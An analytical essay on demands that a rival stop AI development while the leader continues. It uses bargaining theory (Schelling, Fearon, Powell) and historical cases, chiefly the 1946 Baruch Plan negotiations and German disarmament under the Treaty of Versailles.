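# One-sided and phased halts: demands that a rival stop AI development while the leader continues

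## What a one-sided halt asks for, and why the order of steps matters

In a one-sided halt, one state (the rival) stops developing a technology while another that is already ahead (the leader) continues. In artificial intelligence, the demand would be roughly that China end its work on frontier AI (the most capable general models of the day and their successors) while the United States continues. In a milder version, the rival stops now and the leader promises to accept limits later. States argued over similar terms through much of the twentieth century, about armies, battleships and above all nuclear weapons.

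A one-sided halt appeals to a leading government that worries about dangerous AI because it would end the race and preserve the government's lead. If the government slowed down alone, it would give up some of that lead, and if both sides slowed down, it would have to trust its rival. It may also sincerely think that it is the safer of the two to hold the technology. The rival sees only a loss in these terms unless the leader gives something in return.

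As of late November 2026, no government appears to have formally demanded a one-sided halt. The steps Washington and Beijing have agreed on or discussed are much smaller, and none would halt development on either side. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the two presidents agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected later talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, after the November summit, Bessent said the leaders also wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), both presidents had already rejected even a shared slowdown, and calls for one looked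 in China like an American attempt to keep the lead.

### Four ways to divide the duty to stop

The bluntest arrangement permanently divides those who may have the technology from those who may not. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 comes closest to this. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had exploded a device before 1967, and every other member renounces the bomb. The treaty also commits its members to pursue negotiations on disarmament but sets no date, and governments have argued ever since about how permanent the division is supposed to be.

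A phased halt binds both sides, but at different times. If the rival must go first, it stops while it is behind and then waits for the leader to stop. The Treaty of Versailles in 1919 set deadlines for Germany, which had to cut its army to 100,000 men, but set none for the victors to disarm, even though it described the German cut as a step that would make a general limitation of armaments possible.

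In a leader-first sequence, the side that is ahead accepts limits before it expects any from the others. The clearest example from outside arms control is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Industrial countries had to start cutting first, while developing countries could wait ten years longer. Industrial countries could accept that delay more easily because nobody was seeking a military edge in refrigerants.

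Unequal limits bind everyone at the same time, but at different levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States, Britain and Japan battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan's limit was lower, but the two leaders also had to scrap ships and abandon ones they were building.

These arrangements are less distinct than their names suggest. If a phased deal sets no date for the leader's part, it can become a permanent division without anyone announcing one. A freeze that treats both sides identically still preserves whatever gap exists on the day it starts, so a Chinese official could reasonably see a mutual slowdown as a way of keeping China second.

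### Why a threat needs a promise attached

A leader that threatens a rival to make it shut down a running AI programme is using what the economist Thomas Schelling called "compellence". In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he proposed the term for threats meant to make someone act or stop what they are already doing, as distinct from deterrence, which keeps someone from starting something.

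Compelling a rival is harder than deterring one. A state that deters can lay a minefield and wait, hoping the other side never moves. A state that compels has to act first, keep up the pressure until the other side gives way, and set a deadline that leaves enough time to comply but not so much that the other side can ignore it. Its demand also tends to be vaguer. Schelling counted "stop where you are" among the simple demands, but a state demanding a halt to AI work would still have to specify whether the halt covers only training runs above a certain size or also basic research, chip purchases and improvements to models already in use.

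A threat also needs what Schelling called an assurance, a promise that the target will be spared if he complies. "One more step and I shoot" won't stop someone who expects to be shot anyway. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, makes the point that the harm has to depend on the victim's behaviour, since certain death may stun him but leaves him no choice to make. With a deterrent threat, each day that the target stays back and nobody fires helps confirm the assurance. But a compellent threat requires a promise that if he moves back a mile, he won't be told to move back another, and little besides a long record of keeping one's word can demonstrate that in advance.

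The problem is worse when compliance has to last. Schelling argued that when a threat demands that the other side end an activity and never resume it, as an AI halt does, it must come with some pledge, guarantee or hostage, or the threatening side must be able to renew the pressure later. One of his own examples was a simpler case. In June 1945 French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, and President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until they left. The threat worked. Withdrawal was a single act that anyone could see, and once it was done Truman had no reason to keep withholding supplies. A halt to AI development, by contrast, is never finished, because the rival has to keep complying year after year and the leader has to keep its side of the bargain.

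American curbs on AI chips are a different sort of pressure. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new ones among the strains on US–China relations in November. Schelling distinguished coercion, roughly making someone hand a thing over, from brute force, which is taking it. Chip curbs are closer to brute force because they reduce what Chinese developers can build whether or not Beijing agrees to anything. They become compellence once Washington names the act that would lift them. As with any other threat, Washington then has to assure Beijing that it will lift them if Beijing complies.

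### The commitment problem

The assurance is hard to give even if the leader means it. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon, explains why without assuming that anybody is lying. War is costly, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. States can still fail to reach it, because no court or police force can enforce the deal, and one side may later have good reason to break it.

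While the rival has a working AI programme, the leader would give something to see it stop. Both could therefore prefer a deal to racing on, with the rival halting first and the leader paying or limiting itself later. But after the rival halts, its models age and its engineers move to other work, while the leader keeps improving. By the time the leader has to keep its promise, it is stronger than when it made it, it gains less by keeping it, and the rival can do less to punish a breach. The rival can foresee this, so it refuses, and both sides lose a bargain they would have taken if someone could have enforced it.

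The difficulty remains even when, as in Fearon's version, the two states understand each other's motives perfectly and neither is especially greedy. His example is Russia before 1914. Russian leaders might have liked to avert a preventive attack by promising Austria-Hungary restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have found it natural to push harder anyway. Such a deal was, in his words, "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". In Fearon's account, the side that is losing ground acts because of the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear invasion. A rival could likewise turn down a halt simply because it expects worse terms on trade or territory for decades afterwards.

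Finland in 1939 is a closer parallel, because the concession itself would have shifted the balance of power. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they did not trust his intentions and thought he might use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon says only that Stalin's inability to promise restraint credibly may have led or contributed to the war. Giving up an AI programme would likewise change what the other side can demand next.

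*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) found one mechanism behind several of these cases. A state that is about to grow stronger can buy off its adversary only with promises it will still want to keep once it is stronger. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains to divide after each side has what it could secure on its own.

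Fearon and Powell were writing about war, so their argument needs some adjustment to apply to a halt. In their models, the side that is losing ground can attack. A rival that is behind in AI would more ordinarily just keep working, so a failed demand usually ends in a refusal rather than an attack. Powell's condition depends on the size of the shift in power, so it can apply to a rival that is already behind if that rival could still lose a lot of strength.

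The argument therefore depends on how large the shift would be, and people who study AI and war disagree about that. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the run-up to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. But Fearon himself argues, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that even a state with a huge AI-driven advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. If he is right, a China that halted would lose bargaining power and income but could still deter an invasion, so it would need a smaller promise from Washington. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders' beliefs about the technology matter even if they are wrong. A government that expects AI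 to cancel its nuclear deterrent will act as if the shift were enormous.

### The interim period

When a deal requires the rival to act first, the problems arise mostly in the interim period between the rival's first irreversible step and the leader's matching step. Under a permanent division, the leader never takes the matching step.

While the rival has stopped and the leader has not, the rival mainly risks delay by the leader. The leader may decide that conditions are not yet right, elect a government that never liked the deal, or demand further concessions. The rival can restart but may not regain its old position, because the leader has moved ahead in the meantime, possibly a long way if AI speeds up AI research. The threat of answering bad faith in kind may not protect the rival either. Fearon compares states under strong first-strike advantages to two gunslingers, either of whom could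 shoot the other in the back. Tit-for-tat does not help them, however long they expect to live side by side, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate. Whether losing an AI race would be that final is unknown, but a rival that thinks it might be has little reason to stop first.

The leader runs risks too. The rival may continue in secret while the leader relaxes, or take the compensation and then resume development. Checking is difficult because, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues' collection, civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so real monitoring would require access to a state's military and economic secrets. The leader's pressure also weakens over time. Sanctions hurt the side that imposes them, and Schelling warned that a compelling action accomplishes nothing if the state cannot sustain it long enough to produce results.

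If the leader halts first, it takes the risk that the rival will not follow. A leader whose halt is shorter than its lead will still be ahead when it restarts, whereas a rival that halts first has no lead to fall back on. By this reasoning, a short first halt that the other side does not match does less damage to the leader than to the rival, at least while the lead is comfortable. The argument weakens quickly when the lead is small or the leader is unsure how large it is.

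The other obvious remedy is to divide the deal into small steps, but the theory only partly supports it. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of power. If each concession shifts the balance only slightly, they never fight. But the side making the demands takes a little more each round, always too little to be worth resisting. Small steps therefore prevent a breakdown but don't protect the side that concedes. To protect it, the leader has to give up some of its new strength as it gains it. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let others make gains too, which lowered their incentive to attack it. In AI, the equivalent might be giving the rival access to chips or models while its halt is still recent enough to undo.

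### Six questions for the historical cases

Past cases differ so much in their setting that a bare verdict of success or failure says little. A defeated country under occupation and an ally that depends on its protector may both stop, for reasons that would not apply to China. Six questions make the cases comparable:

1. Who stopped, and what exactly did it give up?
2. What did the leader go on doing in the meantime?
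3. In what order did the duties fall due, and did the later ones have dates?
4. What compensation did the halting side receive (security guarantees, fuel, money, trade, technology), and did it arrive before or after the irreversible step?
5. How did each side verify what the other was doing, and could the rival check on the leader at all?
6. How long did the arrangement last, and who ended it?

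## The Baruch Plan of 1946: international control first, American disarmament last

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its government offered to give them up if every other country, which in practice meant the Soviet Union, first accepted international control over the materials and plants needed to make a bomb. Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans should destroy their bombs first and set up control afterwards. The two sides argued at the new United Nations for more than three years, and by the time the talks stopped the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

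### How the stages got into the American plan

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a UN commission on atomic energy that would work in stages, with each completed stage building confidence for the next. The Soviet Union agreed at a meeting of foreign ministers in December. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study prepared for the US Congress, the Soviets accepted the stages mainly in return for a close link between the commission and the Security Council, where they had a veto.

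Early American plans were looser than the one Washington eventually presented. Vannevar Bush, who had directed the government's wartime research, suggested that countries first share basic science and then open their facilities to inspection, after which the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. The State Department revised this in December so that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about later technologies. Secretary of State James Byrnes then left key passages about stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow. President Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to put them back.

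In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department to work out a full American position. The committee got technical advice from a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer did much of the board's thinking. Their work led to the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March.

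The consultants thought inspection alone would not work, since making reactor fuel involves most of the same steps as making a bomb. They therefore wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could keep research and power reactors under licence. Because only the Authority could lawfully enrich uranium, any national enrichment plant would be a violation, and nobody would have to work out what its owners intended. The consultants also wanted the Authority to spread its plants across many countries, so that no single state would hold all of them if the system collapsed.

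David Lilienthal's board of consultants did not want to write about stages. Its first draft said only that a survey of raw materials had to come first. Vannevar Bush, Harvard's president James Conant and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, objected. Nearly seven million men had left the US Army by April 1946, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Bush argued that if the United States gave up its monopoly in one step, the Soviets would have the stronger military. Groves wanted the stages spelled out to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them".

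The consultants worried that this would write distrust of Russia into the plan and make it look like an American diktat. They gave in because someone else would otherwise have written the section. As Wu recounts, they kept it speculative. They fixed only the Authority's first steps, beginning with control of raw materials, and none of these affected American bomb plants. Acheson stated more bluntly in his covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when it made the proposal or when the Authority began work. It would have to stop "at some stage", and the government would decide later when.

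### What each side would have held at each stage

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Before his confirmation, Baruch assured the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that there would be no disclosures without safeguards. In his speech to the commission on 14 June 1946, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority and the general order of the Acheson-Lilienthal report but left more of the mining and refining to private firms.

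Neither Baruch nor the consultants drew up a timetable. The speech, read together with the report, still implies a fairly clear order:

| Stage | What happens | What the United States still has | What the Soviet Union has given up or revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Washington releases enough information to make its proposals understandable | Bombs, plants, continuing production, the secrets of manufacture | Nothing |
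| Treaty in force, Authority founded | Members supply the information the Authority needs for its first tasks | The same, apart from that information | Its veto over punishment for atomic violations |
| Survey of raw materials | The Authority locates uranium and thorium everywhere and takes control of them | Bombs, plants, continuing production | The location and size of its uranium deposits, and access for foreign staff |
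| Takeover of dangerous plants | The Authority manages all large-scale production of bomb material and alone may research explosives | Its bombs, and plants that stay on American soil under the Authority | Any lawful national route to a bomb |
| Control judged adequate and working | Bomb-making stops, existing bombs are disposed of, the Authority receives full know-how | The experience of having built bombs | Nothing further |

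The survey was the main reason the plan's sequence favored the United States. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States had a stockpile, working factories, long-range bombers and bases covering half the globe. Washington was asking Moscow to reveal both cards before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could walk away after the survey having given up very little.

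Walking away would also have left the Soviets in more danger than before. American planners in the late 1940s struggled to choose targets in the Soviet Union because they knew so little about where things were. A survey of mines, followed by free access for the Authority's staff, could have given them a good part of a target list. Soviet leaders could see this danger even without believing that Washington was planning an attack.

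Baruch had a serious argument for putting international control before American disarmament. He pointed out that governments had tried simply renouncing weapons before and had failed. If the Americans destroyed their bombs before anyone could inspect Soviet territory, a secret Soviet programme could continue, leaving only the country that had honoured the deal without a bomb. He also said that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it". That fairly describes what Schelling later called assurance, but Baruch applied it only to the country that already had the weapon.

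Accounts differ on how gradual American disarmament was to be. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, describes the United States cutting its stockpile in defined steps as each stage of control took effect. In his speech, Baruch promised to hand over national control of "activities" in stages, but said that bomb-making would end and existing bombs would be disposed of together, once an "adequate system" was in effective operation. Wu found that the American delegation never gave a more precise timing during the negotiations.

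Baruch did not say who would decide when the system was adequate. He added that the American contribution was subject to his country's constitutional processes, which meant Congress had to approve it. During the talks, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which barred the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective safeguards existed. An approved treaty could override the law, but the Soviets would still have been waiting on a vote by a legislature that had just voted for secrecy.

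Britain had recently seen the United States narrow a similar promise. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed during the war that their countries would keep collaborating on atomic energy afterward. In April 1946 Truman told the British that he took "full and effective cooperation" to cover only basic science, not help with building plants. He gave respectable reasons, including the UN talks themselves. But Britain was an ally that had sent its own scientists to the project, and it had done its part before the United States had to do its own.

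### Punishment without a veto

Baruch's main addition was enforcement, which the Acheson-Lilienthal report had deliberately left out. He listed offences, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work, and demanded swift and certain punishment for each, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He argued that once plants existed in several countries, a state that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months, which left no time for debate.

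Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Wallace all thought the demand pointless. If a major power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a Security Council vote, and a vote would not help if they were unwilling to fight. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and add that Baruch oversold the demand to the American public until he could no longer give it up in negotiations.

The critics were right about open violations but paid less attention to disputed ones. During the transition, someone would have to decide whether a Soviet refusal to admit inspectors to a town was a breach or a misunderstanding. Without a veto, a majority friendly to the United States would decide this while the United States still had its bombs. A Soviet veto could not have stopped an American attack, but it could have prevented the UN from approving it. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet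 delegation, expected that any controlling organisation would in reality probably be American.

In Moscow, the Soviets had agreed to proceed in stages because the commission would answer to the Security Council, where they had a veto. Baruch kept the stages but removed the veto over punishing violations, where it would have mattered most.

### Gromyko's reverse order

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June by proposing a convention that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require the destruction of every existing bomb within three months. Each country would pass its own laws to punish violators, and the veto would stay. One committee would then recommend how to exchange scientific information, and another would study how to ensure compliance.

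The Soviet counterproposal put American disarmament before international control. After three months the United States would have no bombs, there would be no inspectors anywhere, and a Soviet programme could continue undetected, with only Soviet courts to enforce the treaty in the Soviet Union. According to Wu, the Soviets acknowledged that nothing guaranteed a second agreement on control once the first was in force. But they also argued that the American plan was unfair, because Washington could use its monopoly on the bomb to coerce other countries into accepting it. In its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan, the party newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the transition.

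In July Gromyko told the commission that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". In the autumn a scientific committee reported that it saw no technical reason control should be impossible. The Soviet member called its conclusions hypothetical because the information, most of it American, was incomplete.

*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center essay by the historian David Holloway on cables from Stalin's files, traces one notable shift in the formal Soviet position from October to December 1946. Skobel'tsyn had warned Moscow that it appeared to oppose any kind of verification. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported to Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control. He suggested adding permanent control with special inspection bodies,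 set up within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved two days later. This arrangement kept the veto in place, and the Soviet Union still considered the ban on atomic weapons the most urgent step.

On 30 December 1946 the commission voted 10–0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American proposals. (Some accounts give the date as 31 December, when the report went to the Security Council.) The vote achieved little because the Soviet Union could veto the report in the Council. Baruch and his staff resigned, and in March 1947 the Council sent the matter back to the commission.

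### The Soviet terms of 1947 and the offer of 1948

In 1947 the Soviets proposed twelve amendments to the commission's report and, for the first time, gave some detail about the inspection they would accept. Inspectors could visit declared facilities periodically but could not live in the country. A state that wanted to cheat would do it at an undeclared site, and the commission complained that the Soviet terms virtually ignored such sites. American officials said that Moscow's idea of inspection amounted to bookkeeping and reports.

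The amendments also reopened the question of order, since the Soviets wanted the commission to consider whether there should be one treaty or several and, if several, which should come first. They also challenged the Authority's right to research atomic weapons, which Baruch had thought essential for recognising a secret bomb programme. The commission rejected the amendments and adopted its second report in September 1947, again with ten votes in favour. Poland abstained, and this time the Soviet Union voted against.

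In May 1948 the commission reported that it had reached an impasse, and that summer the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's work. At the General Assembly that autumn, Soviet diplomats dropped their demand that prohibition come first. They proposed two conventions, one banning atomic weapons and one establishing control, to be signed and brought into force at the same time.

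This proposal, which seemed to answer the objection that each side wanted the other to go first, failed partly because the two treaties would have required different amounts of work even if they took effect on the same day. A government can destroy a few dozen bombs in weeks, but an international inspectorate has to recruit staff, find the mines, negotiate access and learn what a hidden plant looks like. Baruch had said in 1946 that the Authority would need time to become effective. The United States would have finished destroying its bombs long before anyone could tell whether the Soviet Union was complying. To make the two treaties simultaneous in practice, the negotiators would have had to divide the destruction of bombs into stages and match each stage to a working part of the control system.

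The Soviets also still rejected international ownership of atomic plants, which the majority regarded as the foundation of its plan. In November 1948, Moscow instructed its delegation that national quotas for atomic production were of no use unless atomic weapons were prohibited, according to a directive Holloway describes for the Wilson Center. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. Because its resolutions are not binding, the vote was more useful as propaganda than as a step towards agreement.

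The timing was also poor. The Berlin blockade had begun in mid-1948, and the United States was relying on the bomb to offset Soviet ground forces in Europe. The offer might have provoked a real argument in Washington in early 1946, but it had little chance by then.

### How the interim period actually went

Neither government slowed its programme during the negotiations. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, within six weeks of Baruch's speech. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the tests as a product of rivalry between the armed services, so Washington may not have meant them as a message to Moscow. But they did show that the United States was not restrained by its own offer to give up the bomb.

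The American lead was smaller than almost anyone realised. Declassified figures put the stockpile at about seven bombs in January 1946, when a military planning committee was assuming it had 196. Truman looked shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were. The United States had 13 at the end of that year, 50 in 1948 and more than 100 in 1949.

These numbers help explain why American officials were nervous about their own plan. They feared that talks about control might reveal how small the stockpile was and so weaken whatever diplomatic leverage it gave them. Secrecy hid American weakness as well as Soviet weakness. The stockpile's growth also suggests what the Soviet government would have risked by going first. If it had accepted the plan in 1946 and spent two years on surveys and inspections, it would have faced roughly seven times as many American bombs at the end as at the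 beginning, all of them allowed under Baruch's terms.

Americans disagreed widely about how long their monopoly would last. In September 1944, Bush and Conant had estimated that the lead would hold for three or four years at most. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams 2005) reports that Groves expected the Soviets to need another one to two decades, because he thought they lacked precision industry and good uranium ore. An American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little over three years after Baruch's speech, which surprised most American planners.

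If Groves had been right, the United States could safely have waited for perfect terms. On Bush and Conant's estimate, its bargaining position would soon be much weaker, so an early deal on worse terms might have been better. Many influential officials sided with Groves. Baruch came to believe that America could get what it wanted by insisting: "After all, we've got it and they haven't."

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly more directly. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. This would have been compellence without assurance. Truman's government never adopted the idea. It had few bombs, poor knowledge of the targets and a public tired of war, and it expected Soviet armies to overrun much of Europe in response.

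### Would Stalin have accepted any order?

Most historians who have worked on the Soviet side doubt it. Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. According to Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, whose history of the bomb and the early Cold War Zaidi and Dafoe draw on heavily, he did not much fear atomic weapons or an arms race, and thought he could catch up or compensate with conventional forces. He saw scientific exchange, they write, as a way to extract American secrets, and he opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil. In their reading, the Gromyko plan was propaganda that Moscow never expected anyone to accept.

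Holloway reaches a similar conclusion from the cables. Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to wording, but this does not show that they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They wanted to keep Washington from gaining politically from its monopoly, and for that they needed a counterproposal that sounded reasonable. Holloway also quotes Gromyko, who reflected forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

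Critics of the plan object mostly to the American terms. Barton Bernstein's 1974 article *The Quest for Security* blamed both governments, arguing that neither would take the risks the other required for an agreement. Shane Maddock, a more recent critic, went further, calling the Baruch Plan an obvious propaganda ploy. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory, describes the Soviets as cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal report before they rejected Baruch's version of it. Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". He thought Soviet non-cooperation was essential to explaining its failure, but that Americans also had to ask what they had done wrong. He faulted them for relying on the UN instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly.

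Stalin's approval of inspection bodies in November 1946 and the 1948 offer can support either view. They show that the Soviet position could move. But Molotov suggested the inspection bodies because the Americans were gaining a political advantage, and neither step included any of the terms that would have forced Stalin to stop: permanent inspectors, international ownership or a search for undeclared plants.

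Gromyko's reverse order is weak evidence of what Stalin would have accepted, because Stalin would have given up almost nothing by agreeing to it. He would have renounced a weapon he did not have while the Americans destroyed theirs, and no inspector could have found out whether his own programme had ended. A more informative test would have been an American offer to stop production and destroy some bombs early in return for Soviet acceptance of intrusive inspection, but nobody made that offer. Gromyko's recollection is also limited as evidence because it dates from decades later. It continues with the remark that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons", so it describes a decision made in the belief that the American promise was empty.

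On balance, the sceptics have the stronger case, and a better sequence would probably not have changed Stalin's answer in 1946. The Soviet crash programme began before the plan existed, and Stalin opposed foreign inspectors regardless of which side had to act first. But the United States would have given up little by offering a better sequence, and it might have learned something about Soviet intentions that three years of argument did not reveal.

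Williams instead says Stalin refused because he was close to having his own bomb. That explanation fits 1948 better than 1946, when Soviet scientists were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. Stalin was years away from a weapon and could not be certain the work would succeed, but he still refused to give it up in exchange for a promise of later American disarmament.

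### What Zaidi and Dafoe conclude for later technologies

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study with artificial intelligence in mind. They find that radical schemes for controlling a dangerous technology can win wide support, even from people who care mainly about national power, but that this support is fragile. They call the failure of 1946 overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes, any of which might have been enough. American officials made policy haphazardly, appointed negotiators for domestic political reasons and relied on bad estimates. But Zaidi and Dafoe think that clearer and better-informed policymaking would not have produced a working agreement, and that only very different historical circumstances could have.

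They identify two structural obstacles. First, an agreement has to be carried out at least partly in stages, and each stage helps one side more than the other. This imbalance is harder to correct when the two sides disagree about how strong each of them is. Second, monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side can also expose the other to attack.

The evidence for the first obstacle is very good. Each government proposed an order of steps that protected itself, and each could point to a real danger in the other's. The disagreement about relative strength was just as real, as the figures of seven bombs and 196 show. The second obstacle is well supported on the Soviet side, though the 1947 terms suggest that it was partly a matter of degree, since Moscow would admit visiting inspectors to places it had declared but would not accept resident inspectors or searches.

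The claim that the outcome was "overdetermined" is harder to test against a single case, as Zaidi and Dafoe partly acknowledge when they warn that one large shock could have changed it. One of several alternative histories they imagine, taken from the historian Vladislav Zubok, has Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945 and leaving more accommodating successors. If his death could have made a deal feasible, the structural obstacles were serious but perhaps not decisive. A rival government that wants the technology less than Stalin wanted the bomb might respond differently to the same terms.

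They also suggest that equal strength, both nuclear and conventional, would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. The record gives this little direct support. The American monopoly ended in 1949, and that November the General Assembly suspended the commission's work. The two sides were still far from equal, since the Soviets had tested one bomb and the United States had more than a hundred. But a leader that waits for parity will by then have lost most of what it could have traded. The great powers did reach an agreement in 1968, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it was not symmetrical.

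One technical mistake is relevant to controls on any technology with both civilian and military uses. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, so that countries could hold it without being able to make bombs from it. Other scientists attacked the idea soon after publication, and it never worked as hoped. Baruch played it down in his speech. Uranium also turned out to be far more common than the planners believed, which would have undermined an Authority that depended on controlling every source. If the Soviets had agreed in 1946, the United States might have found within a few years that the controls could not be made adequate, which was its condition for disarming, and it would then have had an honest reason to keep its bombs.

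Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies do most AI work, that far more people can enter the field than could build nuclear weapons, and that other governments find AI development harder to monitor. These differences make verification more difficult and so lengthen the wait before a leader would feel safe doing its part. They also point out that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country is sure it can strike back after an attack, whereas they see no obvious point at which additional AI capability stops being useful. An AI leader that promised to stop later might therefore have more to give up each year it waited.

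## The Treaty of Versailles: Germany disarms on the promise that others will follow

The Soviet Union could reject the Baruch Plan and continue building its own bomb, but Germany had no such choice in 1919. Because it had lost the war, the Treaty of Versailles required it to disarm first, while the victors promised to follow at some later time. The interim period that the atomic negotiators only argued about therefore took place under Versailles.

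### What Germany gave up

Part V of the treaty cut the German army to 100,000 volunteers. Germany had to end conscription and dissolve its general staff. It could not have tanks, poison gas, military aircraft or submarines, and its navy was limited to six old battleships, thirty smaller ships and 15,000 men. None of these limits had an expiry date.

According to Tanner's *From Versailles to Baghdad* (1992), a United Nations study of how victors have controlled defeated armies, the 100,000-man limit on Germany's army was a compromise among the victors. The British wanted Germany to rely on volunteers. The French, who had a conscript army and feared the precedent, agreed in return for a ceiling much lower than the 400,000 men first considered.

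In July 1919, David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, explained to the House of Commons why Germany was being disarmed (Hansard 1919). He argued that training soldiers and converting factories take time, so a Germany without trained men or arsenals could not fight a war of aggression. The victors would be secure at once and would have a long warning if Germany began to rearm.

### What the victors promised

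The preamble to Part V, which Harvard Law School's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919) reproduces, gave a broader reason for Germany to disarm, which was "to render possible the initiation of a general limitation of the armaments" of all nations. The treaty also set up the League of Nations, whose Covenant committed members to the principle of reducing armaments to the lowest point consistent with national safety, but neither text set a date.

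The German delegation offered to accept the disarmament clauses if the Allies admitted Germany to the League, dropped international supervision, and, within two years, reduced their own forces and abolished conscription. The Allies refused. In their reply of 16 June 1919, they said they intended to open negotiations immediately, but only "with a view to the eventual adoption of a scheme" of general reduction. They added that success would depend in large part on Germany carrying out its own obligations. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US arms control agency, includes the reply.

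That last condition let the victors postpone their own disarmament, because they would judge whether Germany had complied and could cite any breach, real or arguable, as a reason to wait. The nuclear powers made a similarly undated promise to disarm in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

Germany also had no means of checking on the victors. Léon Bourgeois, a French delegate, tried to create one by proposing that the League verify the armaments of all its members, mainly to catch cheats. President Woodrow Wilson replied that no nation would consent to such control and that the US Constitution forbade it. The commission drafting the Covenant rejected the French amendment by 12 votes to 3. Although no one was willing to rely on Germany's good faith, Wilson thought League members would have to rely on one another's.

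### Accepting disarmament and submitting to it

Before the armistice of November 1918, Germany accepted Wilson's Fourteen Points as the basis for peace. The fourth called for guarantees "given and taken" that countries would reduce their armaments. Burns and Urquidi read this as a mutual obligation, meaning that Germany had agreed to disarm alongside others.

Germany signed the treaty on 28 June 1919 under threat from the Allies. Papers Past's *Peace of Justice*, a press report from that month, stated that if the German delegation did not declare within five days that it would sign, the armistice would end and the Allies would take whatever steps they thought necessary. Minutes published by the State Department show Allied leaders discussing a blockade if Germany refused.

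Germany's signature is poor evidence that a state free to refuse would accept such terms. The conditions the German delegation requested are better evidence of what such a state would accept, though a defeated delegation may have asked for more than it expected to get. It wanted a deadline for the other side to disarm, a seat at the League of Nations, and no foreign inspectors.

### Inspection and evasion, 1920–1927

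Allied commissions began supervising the disarmament when the treaty came into force in January 1920. Their officers could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, at German expense. Those inspecting the army had made 33,381 visits by 1927, according to Tanner.

The inspectors had trouble deciding what to look for. A British general, Francis Bingham, reported that the machinery for making a sporting rifle and a military one was practically the same. Nitrogen compounds went into both fertiliser and gunpowder. German liaison officers also stalled, sometimes by failing to turn up, which gave factory managers an excuse to refuse entry. The inspectors ended up paying informers for tips about hidden weapons.

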